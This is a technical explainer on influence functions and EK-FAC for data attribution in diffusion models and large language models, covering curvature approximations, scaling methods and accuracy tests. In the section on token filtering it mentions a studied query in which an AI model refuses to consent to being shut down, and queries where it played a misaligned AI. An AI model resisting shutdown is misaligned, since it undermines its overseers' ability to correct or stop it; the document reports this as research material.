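Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. During training, the network predicts the random noise added to an image, and the loss is the squared error averaged over many noise levels. In *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, Mlodozeniec, Eschenhagen and colleagues (2025) quote an earlier study that avoided K-FAC because the method seemed to depend too much on the network's architecture. They answer that diffusion networks consist mainly of linear layers, convolutions and attention, all of which the versions of K-FAC for shared weights can handle.

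The Gauss-Newton matrix depends on which part of the calculation one treats as linear. Treating the network's output as linear in the parameters gives the matrix G used for influence functions elsewhere. Treating exp(−loss) as linear gives the empirical Fisher, which earlier attribution methods for diffusion models used.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prefer G because it equals the Hessian under a weaker condition, which requires the network to be linear but not the exponentiated loss. To compute G from gradients, they replace the true noise with the network's prediction plus fresh Gaussian noise, the squared-error counterpart of sampling labels. They chose K-FAC-expand for the shared weights and added the eigenvalue correction.

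They compared these choices using the linear datamodelling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs across models retrained on random subsets of the data. Each entry uses the damping value that worked best for that method.

| Matrix and variant | K-FAC | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| G, expand | 0.206 | 0.267 |
| G, reduce | 0.075 | 0.188 |
| Empirical Fisher, expand | 0.176 | 0.252 |
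| Empirical Fisher, reduce | 0.062 | not tested |

For comparison, predictions from actual retraining scored 0.503.

The choice between expand and reduce mattered more than the choice of matrix. Mlodozeniec and colleagues find the small gap between the matrices unsurprising, because K-FAC-expand treats each noisy version of an image separately, so the two estimates differ only in their targets. They can't explain why K-FAC-reduce did so much worse here than in studies of training, because the loss, the architecture, the amount of data and the purpose all differed. They also didn't measure how close any approximation was to the exact matrix.

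### A check against explicit curvature

*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* includes a direct check of this kind. In tests small enough to write out the curvature matrix, EK-FAC had a cosine similarity of between 0.997 and 0.9996 with the explicit calculation. The researchers built EK-FAC "at the example level", which appears to mean that they measured the eigenvalues using each example's whole gradient, as Grosse and colleagues do. The tests covered "dense, ragged, and masked conditions", presumably sequences of equal length, of different lengths, and with some positions excluded.

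The appendix that reports these figures doesn't state whether the cosine compares the matrices or the results of applying their inverses to a gradient. It also omits the damping, the size of the tests, and any figure for EK-FAC built token by token.

If the cosine compares matrices, it mostly reflects the large eigenvalues. In the two-token example above, EK-FAC's matrix has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the exact block, yet its inverse is at least 11 times too small for a gradient along (1, 0, 0, −4). If the cosine compares inverses applied to a gradient, heavy damping can bring it close to 1 for any matrix, because both inverses then mostly rescale the gradient. In either case, the cosine is unaffected by an error in overall scale, such as a factor of T. The check is good evidence that the construction works in small cases, but the paper's influence scores use about 600 million parameters,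 too many to write out the exact matrix.

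## How is the computation run on a large language model?

Running EK-FAC on a language model takes two passes over a sample of text to fit the curvature, a few matrix products for each query, and a gradient for each candidate training sequence. Most of the computation goes into the training gradients, and much of the engineering since 2023 has aimed to reduce it.

### The procedure

A query is usually a prompt and a completion, and f is the log-probability of the completion given the prompt, so training sequences with positive scores make the completion more likely.

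1. Run sample text through the model. At each position, sample a label from the model's prediction, backpropagate the summed loss, and add each token's aaᵀ and ggᵀ to running averages. These averages are A and S for each layer.
2. Diagonalise A and S to get the eigenvectors Q_A and Q_S.
3. Go through the text again with sampled labels. Rotate each sequence's whole gradient into the eigenvectors' coordinates, square its entries and average them to get the measured eigenvalues Λ.
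4. Compute the gradient of f for the query. In each layer, rotate it, divide each entry by Λᵢⱼ + λ, and rotate it back.
5. Compute the loss gradient of a candidate training sequence, this time using its real next tokens as labels. In each layer, take its dot product with the result of step 4.
6. Add up the dot products over the layers and reverse the sign.

Steps 1 to 3 run once per model, and a fine-tuned version counts as a new model because its weights differ. Step 4 runs once per query. If all the queries are ready before the scan begins, each training sequence needs only one gradient computation. Steps 5 and 6 still require a separate dot product and sum for every pair of query and training sequence.

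### Fitting EK-FAC to a model with 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues applied this procedure to four pretrained transformers with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The training sequences were 512 tokens long. Many of the queries were answers from an early version of Anthropic's AI assistant, whose underlying model was larger than any of the four.

Grosse and colleagues calculated influence only through the weights of the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) and treated the attention weights, embeddings and normalisation parameters as fixed. MLPs hold most of a transformer's parameters, and earlier research had located factual knowledge in them. The researchers acknowledge that leaving out the other parameters probably misses some of the influence.

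Each layer has its own damping term λ, equal to 0.1 times the mean of the layer's measured eigenvalues. Rotation doesn't change the length of a vector, so this mean is also the average squared pseudo-gradient per weight. Because λ scales with the curvature, a coding error that made every eigenvalue 100 times too large would also make λ 100 times too large, and the ranking of training sequences wouldn't change.

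The rule can still damp most directions heavily. Suppose 1% of a layer's eigenvalues are 100 and the rest are 0.01. Their mean is about 1, so λ is about 0.1. In 99% of the directions, the calculation divides by 0.11 instead of 0.01. Using a different λ for each layer also changes the proximal Bregman response function, because its penalty on moving the weights then varies by layer.

Storage is a bigger problem than computation at this stage. Relative to the size of a layer's weight matrix, the eigenvectors and measured eigenvalues take up

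**M/P + P/M + 1.**

EK-FAC stores 5.25 numbers per weight for the GPT-2 layer discussed earlier (M = 768, P = 3,072). The same ratio applies to both weight matrices of a typical transformer MLP, because one expands its input fourfold and the other shrinks it back. If a 52-billion-parameter model has MLPs of this shape and they hold two thirds of its weights, EK-FAC needs to store about 180 billion numbers for them, or 730 gigabytes at four bytes each.

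For their largest model, Grosse and colleagues therefore split A and S into two diagonal blocks each and set the entries between the blocks to zero. This halves the storage for the factors and eigenvectors and cuts the work of diagonalising them by a factor of four. In the GPT-2 layer, it would lower the overhead from 5.25 to 3.125. The split ignores correlations between the two halves of the inputs and between the two halves of the pre-activations, so it divides the weight matrix into four tiles and treats them as independent. Grosse and colleagues count two blocks per layer, but the Kronecker product of two matrices with two blocks each has four. They tested the split with five queries on the 810-million-parameter model, and the scores correlated only slightly less well with those from full EK-FAC.

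### Why the training gradients become the bottleneck

Once the fit is complete, preconditioning a query in the GPT-2 layer takes about as much work as computing the layer's gradient for five sequences of 512 tokens. In a layer ten times as wide, it takes about as much work as computing that layer's gradient for 50 sequences. But Grosse and colleagues scanned over five million sequences, and computing that many gradients in the GPT-2 layer would take about a million times as much work as preconditioning one query.

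Searching a whole pretraining corpus would require about as much computation as pretraining the model, which Grosse and colleagues estimate costs millions of dollars. A simple implementation would repeat this search for every query. They tried to reduce the work by computing gradients for fewer sequences and sharing each gradient among many queries.

### Filtering by shared words

The first method uses TF-IDF, a standard technique in text search, to select the 10,000 sequences that best match the query's tokens. A token's weight is

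log((C − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5) + 1),

where C is the number of documents in the corpus and n is the number that contain the token. In a corpus of a million documents, a token that occurs in 100 of them has a weight of 9.2, while one that occurs in half of them has a weight of 0.7. A document's score is the sum of the weights of the tokens it shares with the query. The published formula also contains a constant, k₁ = 1.5, but this cancels because the formula only records whether a token occurs in a document and not how often.

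Filtering makes a search feasible but biases its results towards sequences that share words with the query. In one query, the assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequences in an unfiltered scan included a story about a man close to death in a desert, which shares few words with the query. A filter based on shared tokens tends to remove such examples, although Grosse and colleagues consider them among the most interesting. Filtering also makes queries hard to compare, because differences between their influential sequences may come from the model or the filter.

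The same bias helps in a search for copied text. If the assistant's answer had repeated a training passage almost word for word, the filter would probably have selected that passage. Grosse and colleagues found no near-identical sentences for the queries in which the assistant played a misaligned AI, which is evidence against simple copying.

### Sharing one scan among many queries

A training gradient doesn't depend on the query, so one scan of the training data can be used for many queries if their preconditioned gradients all fit in memory. At full size they don't fit, because each is as large as the MLP weights. Saving the training gradients to disk doesn't help, since loading one takes longer than computing it again.

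Grosse and colleagues solve this by storing each layer's preconditioned query gradient as a matrix of rank 32, the product of a P × 32 matrix U and a 32 × M matrix Vᵀ. In the GPT-2 layer, this takes 19 times less space than the full gradient, and the saving grows with the width of the layer. The approximation also simplifies the dot product with a training gradient, which becomes

Σ_t (Uᵀg_t) · (Vᵀa_t),

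so there is no need to form the training gradient itself.

Before preconditioning, the gradient's rank can't exceed the number of tokens in the query, because each token contributes one outer product. After EK-FAC's entry-by-entry division, the rank can exceed this limit. But rank-32 approximations caused negligible error in the scores for the 52-billion-parameter model, and they let hundreds of queries fit in memory at once. Different damping values can also share a scan if each is treated as another query.

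Even with query batching, calculating the training gradients took more compute than any other step in most of the experiments. Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the pretraining corpus, so they probably missed sequences more influential than any they found.

### Projecting the activations and gradients separately

Another solution is to compress every training gradient, store it, and reuse it for later queries. A common way to compress a gradient is to multiply it by a random matrix with far fewer rows than columns, but for a large model this matrix is enormous. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn et al., 2024) avoids this problem with LoGra, a method that uses the same structure as K-FAC.

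LoGra takes one small matrix R_a for the activations and another, R_g, for the backpropagated gradients, and uses their Kronecker product as the projection. The mixed-product rule gives

**(R_a ⊗ R_g)(a ⊗ g) = R_a a ⊗ R_g g.**

Projecting the two short vectors separately therefore projects the whole gradient without forming it. For a sequence, LoGra sums the results over the tokens.

If R_a and R_g have 64 rows each, the compressed gradient in the GPT-2 layer has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries instead of 2.4 million, and the two matrices have about 250,000 entries in total. An ordinary projection to the same size would need a matrix with 9.7 billion entries. For a model with eight billion parameters and about 4,000 projected dimensions, Choe and colleagues estimate that the projection matrices take up about 1 gigabyte for LoGra and 128 terabytes for the ordinary method.

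LoGra is also easy to add to existing code. One adds the term R_gᵀBR_a a to the layer's usual output Wa, where B is a small matrix of zeros. The extra term is zero, so the model behaves as before, but the gradient with respect to B is the projected gradient (R_g g)(R_a a)ᵀ, which automatic differentiation computes like any other gradient.

In the compressed space, the curvature matrix for a layer is small enough to write out and invert directly, so LoGra doesn't need the approximation A ⊗ S. LoGra's error comes from the parts of the gradient that the projection discards.

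Grosse and colleagues had doubted that low-dimensional projections would work. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ, a typical gradient's squared component is about μ. The inverse divides by μ + λ, where λ is the damping, so the direction typically contributes about μ/(μ + λ) to a score. Without damping, this is 1 for every direction, and a projection that keeps only a few directions would lose nearly everything. Choe and colleagues use the same expression to argue that projection can work, because with damping, directions whose eigenvalues are far below λ contribute almost nothing and can be discarded with little harm. So the disagreement is about how many eigenvalues exceed λ and whether the projection keeps those directions. One version of LoGra tries to keep them by using the leading eigenvectors of A and S instead of random matrices. This version did relatively poorly on GPT-2, possibly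 because the implementation ignored weight sharing across tokens, so Choe and colleagues chose random matrices for large language models.

They compared LoGra with EK-FAC on Llama 3 8B Instruct, using a billion tokens of web text and one A100 graphics processor.

| | EK-FAC | LoGra |
|---|---|---|
| Initial pass, tokens per second | 1,740 for A and S, 419 for eigenvalues | 4,696 |
| Disk storage | 89 GB | 3.5 TB |
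| Scoring with 4 queries at a time, pairs per second | 12.2 | 1,600 |
| Scoring with 256 queries at a time, pairs per second | not tested | 79,004 |

Choe and colleagues estimate that EK-FAC would need 11,300 processor-hours to score the whole dataset for 256 queries. At the measured speeds, LoGra would take about 59 hours to build its store and less than two hours to score the queries. At the cloud prices they quote, EK-FAC would cost roughly $45,000, and LoGra would cost roughly $250 plus about $75 a month for storage.

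The paper's headline figure, a 6,500-fold increase in throughput, comes from running LoGra on 256 queries at a time and EK-FAC on four. With four queries each, LoGra was 131 times faster. EK-FAC's query gradients apparently weren't stored at rank 32 in this comparison. Storing them that way would have let many more queries share each training gradient.

### Successors to LoGra

With LoGra, loading the stored gradients becomes the bottleneck. In one test with 233,000 training examples and 1,000 queries, LoGra took 211 seconds, and *LoRIF* reports that loading accounted for 96% of that time. LoRIF therefore approximates each projected gradient with a low-rank matrix, usually of rank 1. At rank 1, a 64 × 64 gradient takes up 128 numbers instead of 4,096. This reduced the time to 11 seconds.

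For the same storage, a larger projection at rank 1 gave better attribution than a smaller one at higher rank, even though a rank-1 matrix is a crude summary of a sequence with hundreds of tokens. Larger projections also make the curvature matrix larger, because it has a row and a column for every projected dimension. With 150,000 dimensions in a layer, it takes up more than 80 gigabytes. LoRIF keeps only the matrix's leading eigenvectors and treats the remaining eigenvalues as zero, so the inverse divides by λ in all other directions. This cut the time further, to 7 seconds. The largest experiment covered a 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples.

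*GraSS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the compression step instead. The gradient of a single example often contains many zeros, because activation functions such as ReLU set some units' outputs to zero. These zeros don't make an ordinary random projection faster, since it spreads every entry over the whole compressed vector. GraSS first keeps only a subset of the gradient's entries. It then gives each one a random sign and adds it to a single randomly chosen position in the compressed vector, so zeros require no work. FactGraSS, a version for linear layers, does this without forming the full gradient. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it compressed gradients up to 165% faster than the previous best method.

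Like LoRIF, GraSS saves a separate pass with sampled labels by using the empirical Fisher, which it builds from the stored training gradients.

### Practice in 2026

Researchers still use EK-FAC itself when the candidate set is small enough, as in studies of fine-tuning. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it to find fine-tuning examples that affect whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They ran Kronfluence, an open-source package for EK-FAC influence, on four models of one to seven billion parameters. They fitted the curvature on the entire fine-tuning set, covered only MLP layers, and left the remaining settings at the package's defaults. Other open-source tools include LogIX, which Choe and colleagues released with LoGra; EleutherAI's Bergson; and curvlinops, a PyTorch library for working with curvature matrices.

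The amount of data used to fit the curvature varies widely. Sindlinger and colleagues used about five million sentences, whereas *Steering by Influence* used 100 Wikipedia extracts as a stand-in for the training data of two models with two to three billion parameters. If each extract supplies one gradient, every measured eigenvalue is an average of only 100 squared gradient components. Its standard error is about 14% if the components are roughly Gaussian, and larger if a few extracts dominate. The directions of high curvature may also differ between Wikipedia and the original training data.

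*Steering by Influence* also covers only the MLPs, partly on the grounds that K-FAC isn't defined for attention. That claim is too strong, because the versions of K-FAC for shared weights cover attention's query, key and value projections.

There is no standard damping value. Setting it to 0.1 times the mean eigenvalue requires no tuning. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead chose the value whose influence estimates best predicted the results of retraining, which requires retraining many models.

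Recent studies often measure influence on a behaviour instead of on one completion, which can reduce the number of queries. Luo and colleagues average the log-probabilities of 300 refusals, so they need only one preconditioned gradient. *Steering by Influence* divides each completion's log-probability by its length, then subtracts the result for a neutral completion from the result for one expressing the concept under study. It averages the gradients over many such pairs, which should cancel features specific to one prompt.

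*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) takes the gradient of an activation along a direction that represents a concept, such as "evil". The rest of the procedure is unchanged, and it takes about as long as it does for an ordinary query. With models of seven to eight billion parameters, scoring 1,000 training examples took 1,170 seconds for the concept and 1,161 seconds for an ordinary query. At that rate, a million examples would take 13 days. A much simpler method, which uses no gradients or curvature, takes the dot product of each example's activations with the concept direction. It scored the same 1,000 examples in 57 seconds.

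### Dividing a score among layers

K-FAC and EK-FAC treat layers as independent, so a score is a sum with one term per layer:

**influence = −Σ_ℓ q_ℓᵀ(Ĝ_ℓ + λ_ℓI)⁻¹r_ℓ,**

where q_ℓ and r_ℓ are the parts of the query gradient and the training gradient that belong to layer ℓ, and Ĝ_ℓ is the layer's EK-FAC block. *Steering by Influence* uses these terms to give each example a different weight in each layer.

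The score divides cleanly by layer only because of the block-diagonal approximation. In the earlier two-weight network, every entry of G is 1 and each weight is its own layer. Suppose the query and the training example both have the gradient (1, 1), and λ is 0.1. Leaving out the minus sign, the exact score is 0.95, the sum of 5.24 from each layer and −4.76 from each of the two terms that link the layers. There is no unique way to divide the linking terms between the layers. The block-diagonal version has no linking terms and gives each layer 0.91, for a total of 1.82.

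The choice of damping also affects comparisons between layers. In directions where the curvature is small, a layer's contribution is roughly proportional to 1/λ_ℓ, so a different damping rule can make some layers look more important. *Steering by Influence* avoids this problem by rescaling the scores within each layer.

Grosse and colleagues found that, on average, influence was spread evenly across the layers. The top and bottom layers mostly linked sequences with similar wording, while the middle layers linked more abstract content. *Steering by Influence* reports scores concentrated in the middle layers, but its queries were about concepts such as toxicity. Neither result includes influence through attention weights.

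### Dividing a score among tokens

The training gradient is a sum over tokens, so each layer's term splits further into one part per token. These parts show which passage of a long sequence matters, but don't measure the effect of an individual word. A token's activations contain information from earlier tokens, and its backpropagated gradient contains information from later predictions. If attention gathers a sentence's content at a full stop, the sentence's influence may appear in the full stop's part.

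The position of a highlighted word is also easy to misread, because the model predicts the next token at each position. If the phrase "President George Washington" is influential because the model learns to predict "George", the highlighted word is "President". Grosse and colleagues report that they learned little from whether an individual token's influence was positive or negative.

Grosse and colleagues also describe two more direct measures of a token's influence. The first estimates the effect of removing one token's prediction from the training loss. It takes a small step from the trained weights in the direction of the preconditioned query gradient and records how much the log-probability of each token in the training sequence changes. Tokens that become more likely are those whose prediction supports the query. The whole sequence needs only two forward passes, one before the step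 and one after. The second measure estimates a token's effect as an input by shrinking its embedding, the vector that represents it, and takes two backward passes. Grosse and colleagues weren't satisfied with this definition of removing an input but found no better one.

For the query "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen", the simple division highlighted the word "of" in the most influential sequence. The measure for inputs gave the most weight to "water", and the measure for predictions gave the most to "hydrogen".

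## How accurate are the resulting influence scores?

Researchers can't observe an example's true influence on a large network, so they check influence scores in three ways:

- They compare the scores with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the response that the damped formula approximates.
- They retrain the network on different subsets of the data and check whether the scores predicted the results.
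- They look at the top-ranked training examples and check whether these have a property that should matter for the query.

EK-FAC's scores agree well with the PBRF but predict the results of retraining only moderately well. The share of its top-ranked examples that have the expected property varies greatly from one property to another.

### Agreement with the PBRF

Grosse and colleagues used the PBRF to test EK-FAC before applying it to larger models. They ran the test on small networks for regression and image classification, and on a language model with 810 million parameters. For each task they chose 500 training points and 10 measurements, such as the loss on a test example. They minimised the PBRF objective directly for each training point and compared the resulting changes in the measurements with those EK-FAC predicted.

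EK-FAC's predictions correlated with the actual changes about as well as LiSSA's, and both methods did better than plain dot products of gradients. EK-FAC was also far faster.

This test checks the linear approximation and the inverse, but it can't show whether the PBRF is the right target. Bae and colleagues' estimates matched the PBRF closely but often failed to predict the results of retraining.

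The tie with LiSSA is weaker evidence for EK-FAC than it looks, because LiSSA should win if it runs to convergence. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* explains what happens when it stops early. After J steps with step size α, LiSSA's result is approximately

(G + (λ + 1/(αJ))I)⁻¹v.

Stopping early therefore acts like extra damping. With α = 0.1 and J = 1,000, the extra damping is 0.01. If λ is set to 0.0001, the actual damping is about a hundred times what was intended. This may be one reason LiSSA has done badly in some published comparisons, sometimes worse than plain gradient dot products.

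### The linear datamodelling score

Retraining without a single example is a poor test, because random initialisation and data order usually change the network more than the missing example does. The linear datamodelling score (LDS) uses large groups of examples instead. The calculation for one query is:

1. Draw M random subsets of the training data, S₁ to S_M, each usually containing half of it.
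2. Train the network several times on each subset with different random seeds, and average the output f over the seeds.
3. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the influence scores of the examples in it.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, which compares only their rank orders.

In one formula,

**LDS = rank correlation over j of (Σ_{z in Sⱼ} score(z), average f after training on Sⱼ).**

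The final figure is an average over many queries. A value of 1 means the scores put the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means they have no predictive value. Even perfect scores fall short of 1 if there are too few retrained networks to average out the randomness.

As a small example, take the data 0, 2, 3 and 7, and let f be the mean, which is 3 for the full dataset. The influence of each point is its difference from the mean, which gives −3, −1, 0 and 4. The influences for the subset {0, 7} sum to 1, and its actual mean is 3.5. For {2, 3}, the sum is −1 and the actual mean is 2.5. Ranking all six two-point subsets by these sums gives the same order as ranking them by their actual means, so the LDS is 1.

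Now suppose a faulty method gives the 7 a score of 0.4 instead of 4. The sum for {0, 7} falls to −2.6, below the sum for {2, 3}, so these two subsets swap ranks. The other four keep their ranks, and the LDS is still 0.94 despite a tenfold error in the score of the most influential point.

The LDS therefore doesn't measure the quality of a list of top-ranked examples. With 1,600 training examples, each prediction is a sum of 800 scores, and the ten largest may contribute little to it. The LDS also tests the influence formula far outside the range it was derived for, because the formula describes a tiny change in one example's weight and the LDS removes half the data. The test is still informative because, in practice, a network's outputs are approximately a linear function of which examples are in the training set.

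### Which approximation costs the most accuracy?

Hong and colleagues used the LDS to compare the chain of approximations from the Hessian to K-FAC. They trained networks with tanh activations on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 × 8 pixels. For each setting, they did 5,000 retrainings, 50 on each of 100 random halves of the data. The networks were small enough to write out and invert every matrix directly.

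They found a consistent ordering, from best to worst:

1. the Hessian
2. the Gauss-Newton matrix G, sometimes about equal to the Hessian
3. G with only the blocks within layers
4. EK-FAC
5. K-FAC.

Matrices closer to the Hessian generally gave better influence scores. This wasn't guaranteed, because the influence formula is itself an approximation, and computing it more exactly might not better predict the results of retraining.

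To measure closeness, they multiplied training gradients v by the approximate inverse Ĥ⁻¹ and then by the true Hessian. If the inverse is right, this returns v, so the error is the average of

‖HĤ⁻¹v − v‖² / ‖v‖².

They then calculated the share that each step in the chain contributed to the total increase in error and to the total fall in LDS. The table gives both shares for networks with eight layers of 16 units.

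| Step | Share of error: 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs | Share of LDS drop: 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to G | 3.5% | 2.6% | 0.04% | 71.6% | 19.4% | 5.2% |
| G to its layer blocks | 6.7% | 12.6% | 8.3% | 13.1% | 26.3% | 47.0% |
| Layer blocks to EK-FAC | 29.6% | 26.8% | 50.7% | −2.3% | 30.4% | 8.7% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2% | 58.1% | 41.0% | 17.6% | 24.0% | 39.2% |

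Each column adds up to 100%, so the LDS figures are shares of the total drop between the Hessian and K-FAC. The paper's text gives the first figure in "pp" (percentage points), which would mean the LDS itself fell by 0.716. Shares in different columns can't be compared as amounts because the total drop differs. The five methods' scores moved closer together as training went on, so 47% at 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) may be a smaller loss than 26% at 100.

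K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues, which EK-FAC corrects, caused most of the approximation error at 10 and 100 epochs. At 1,000 epochs, the longest training length, the step from the layer blocks to EK-FAC contributed more (50.7%, against 41.0% for the wrong eigenvalues). That step keeps the right curvature along each of K-FAC's eigenvectors but ignores the interactions between them, an error EK-FAC can't correct.

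According to the abstract, K-FAC's eigenvalues account for most of both the error and the loss of influence quality. The tables support this only for the error, and only in some settings. The step from EK-FAC to K-FAC accounted for more than half of the error in five of the eight combinations of training time, depth and width. Its largest share of the LDS drop was 45.6%, in a network with one hidden layer.

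The approximation that adds the most error thus does not always harm the scores most. After 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with G added only 3.5% of the error but caused 71.6% of the LDS drop. At that stage, the gradients of the training loss with respect to the network's outputs are still large, so the residual part of the Hessian is large. Keeping this part helped, which is somewhat surprising because negative eigenvalues in the Hessian can reverse the predicted direction of a change. The intervals around the scores were wide for networks trained this briefly. The negative entry in the table, where EK-FAC predicted retraining slightly better than the exact layer blocks, may be noise.

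One reason for the mismatch is that the error measure is much larger for underestimated eigenvalues than for overestimated ones. Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue μ, an approximation with eigenvalue μ̂ has an error of (μ/μ̂ − 1)², which is 0.81 if μ̂ is ten times too large and 81 if it is ten times too small. A few eigenvalues that K-FAC badly underestimates could therefore dominate its total error, although they may affect a rank correlation much less.

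Deeper networks had larger errors and a lower LDS for all five methods, and the eigenvectors of K-FAC matched those of the exact blocks less closely. Omitting the blocks between layers caused 8.8% of the LDS drop with one hidden layer and about 25% with four or eight. Width had a smaller effect.

### An inverse without damping

Large-scale influence calculations add a damping term λ to every eigenvalue. Hong and colleagues didn't, because they thought damping would blur the differences between the matrices they wanted to compare. They instead used a truncated inverse, which divides by each eigenvalue larger than 0.0001 in magnitude and discards the remaining directions.

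Truncation and damping treat small eigenvalues differently. Suppose the true eigenvalue is 0.00011 and an approximation gives 0.00009. The truncated inverse multiplies the corresponding component of the gradient by about 9,100 with the true eigenvalue and by 0 with the approximate one. With damping of λ = 0.0001, the multipliers are about 4,800 and 5,300. A small error in an eigenvalue near the cut-off can therefore change a score greatly under truncation but only slightly under damping.

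This probably makes errors in the eigenvalues look more harmful than they would be in practice. K-FAC and EK-FAC share eigenvectors, so the comparison depends entirely on their eigenvalues. Truncation also removes the flattest directions, where a damped inverse multiplies the gradient most. Hong and colleagues didn't vary the cut-off or repeat the comparison with damping. Their ranking is good evidence for small networks and nearly undamped inverses, but it doesn't show how much EK-FAC improves on K-FAC when λ is a tenth of the mean eigenvalue, as in Grosse and colleagues' work.

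### Removing EK-FAC's error

ASTRA, which repeatedly corrects EK-FAC's answer using products with the true G, provides a test with damping and with larger networks. In the experiments of *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps. The paper also compares ASTRA's convergence with LiSSA's in four settings. A step size of 0.01 worked for ASTRA in all four, while the best step size for LiSSA ranged from 0.01 to 1.

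The researchers compared EK-FAC and ASTRA on two regression datasets, three image datasets, and GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The ground truth for GPT-2 alone required fine-tuning 1,000 models. Both methods used the same formula with the same damping, so the differences in LDS come from the accuracy of the inverse-Hessian-vector product.

ASTRA scored higher in almost all settings, with an LDS of around 0.5 in many of them. Averaging the influence scores over several networks trained with different seeds often raised the LDS to 0.6. The largest gain was for ResNet-9, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. With averaging, EK-FAC scored 0.25 and ASTRA 0.6.

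In that network, EK-FAC's approximations more than halved the predictive value of the scores. ASTRA corrects several errors at once, so the experiment doesn't show which of them caused the loss. It restores the blocks between layers and the links between K-FAC's eigenvectors, and it reduces the noise from drawing only one label per input. In convolutional layers, it also corrects the assumption that gradients at different image locations are uncorrelated. That assumption probably explains why ResNet-9 gained the most, and it makes 0.25 a poor guide to EK-FAC's accuracy in networks without convolutions.

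Averaging over seeds helped ASTRA more than it helped EK-FAC. On the FashionMNIST clothing images, for example, the advantage of an accurate inverse was much larger after averaging. This may be because averaging cancels errors that vary between networks, such as those from ending in a different minimum, but doesn't remove the structural errors that EK-FAC repeats in every network.

Even with an accurate inverse, the LDS was well below 1. The gap comes from treating retraining as a small, linear change from one set of trained weights, and from noise in the retrained networks.

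A further experiment on MNIST digits and FashionMNIST showed that flat directions contribute to accuracy. The researchers projected ASTRA's solution onto the eigenvectors whose EK-FAC eigenvalues exceeded a threshold, which they lowered tenfold at a time from 0.1 to 0.00001. The LDS rose each time they included flatter directions, and it kept rising during the iterations after the steep directions had settled. They set λ to 0.0001 to make this visible, and heavier damping would reduce the contribution of the flat directions. The result suggests that Hong and colleagues' truncation, LiSSA runs that stop early, and any compression that keeps only the leading eigenvectors may lose accuracy.

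ASTRA computes a few hundred products with G per query. These add a modest amount of computation if gradients for the whole training set must then be computed, but they make up most of the computation if those gradients are already stored.

The same correction also helps SOURCE, a form of unrolled differentiation that doesn't assume the network has converged. SOURCE divides a training run into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant in each. Its formula contains one inverse-Hessian-vector product per segment, and computing these products with ASTRA instead of EK-FAC raised the LDS in most settings.

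### Agreement with another solver

In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a rank correlation of 0.612 for EK-FAC. This is not an LDS, because it compares EK-FAC's scores with those from the conjugate-gradient solver rather than with the results of retraining. They trained a small transformer on newspaper text, with about 1.6 million weights in its MLP and attention layers, and scored 500 training examples for each of ten queries.

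| Method | Rank correlation with conjugate gradients | One-time preparation | Time for one query and 500 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradients | reference | none | 914 seconds |
| LiSSA | 0.518 | none | 1.254 hours |
| EK-FAC | 0.612 | 1.168 hours | 3.574 seconds |
| EK-FAC, MLP layers only | 0.523 | 1.141 hours | 2.645 seconds |
| Gradient dot product | 0.219 | none | 5.847 seconds |
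| TRAK | 0.013 | 18.633 hours | 0.047 seconds |

Fitting EK-FAC's factors and eigenvalues takes 1.168 hours and happens once. Scoring all 500 candidates for one query then takes 3.574 seconds, so EK-FAC is faster overall than conjugate gradients from the fifth query onwards. Differences of a few seconds in the last column mean little. EK-FAC's time is shorter than the dot product's even though it needs the same gradients and then does extra work, so the difference must come from how the researchers implemented the two methods.

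The reference scores are also uncertain. Conjugate gradients and LiSSA should approach the same answer if they solve the same damped equation, yet their scores correlated at only 0.518, so at least one of them was probably far from converged. EK-FAC's scores had a correlation of 0.612 with those of one of these solvers, which is higher than the solvers' correlation with each other. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure EK-FAC's accuracy.

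TRAK is designed to predict the effects of retraining. It compresses gradients with a random projection and combines the results from several networks trained on random subsets of the data. Its scores show almost no agreement with those from conjugate gradients, but this doesn't settle how well they predict the effects of retraining.

The comparison is more useful for deciding which layers to include. Attention layers held 25% of the weights that Bao and colleagues analysed but contributed only 14.5% of the total influence. They conclude that large models can be analysed through their MLP layers alone, as Grosse and colleagues did. But leaving out the attention layers lowered the correlation from 0.612 to 0.523, which is about the same as LiSSA's correlation.

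### Influence without a Hessian

Another approach avoids the inverse altogether and measures how losses vary together as the weights move. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, sample many sets of weights near the trained ones. Each sampling step follows the gradient of the training loss, adds random noise, and pulls the weights back towards their starting point with strength γ. The Bayesian influence of an example z on an output f is then

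**−Cov(L(z, θ), f(θ)),**

where the covariance is over the sampled weights. If f is the loss on a query, and the two losses tend to rise and fall together, training on z should lower the query's loss.

This reduces to the familiar formula when the weights stay close to a minimum. The sampled weights then have approximately a Gaussian distribution, with covariance matrix (NH + γI)⁻¹. (The N appears because the method uses the sum of the training losses instead of their average.) If L and f are nearly linear over this small region, their covariance is

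∇fᵀ(NH + γI)⁻¹∇L(z) = (1/N) ∇fᵀ(H + (γ/N)I)⁻¹∇L(z).

With the minus sign, this is the damped influence of adding an example with weight 1/N, where the damping is λ = γ/N. Sampling replaces computing the inverse, because the sampled weights vary most in the directions where the training loss is flat.

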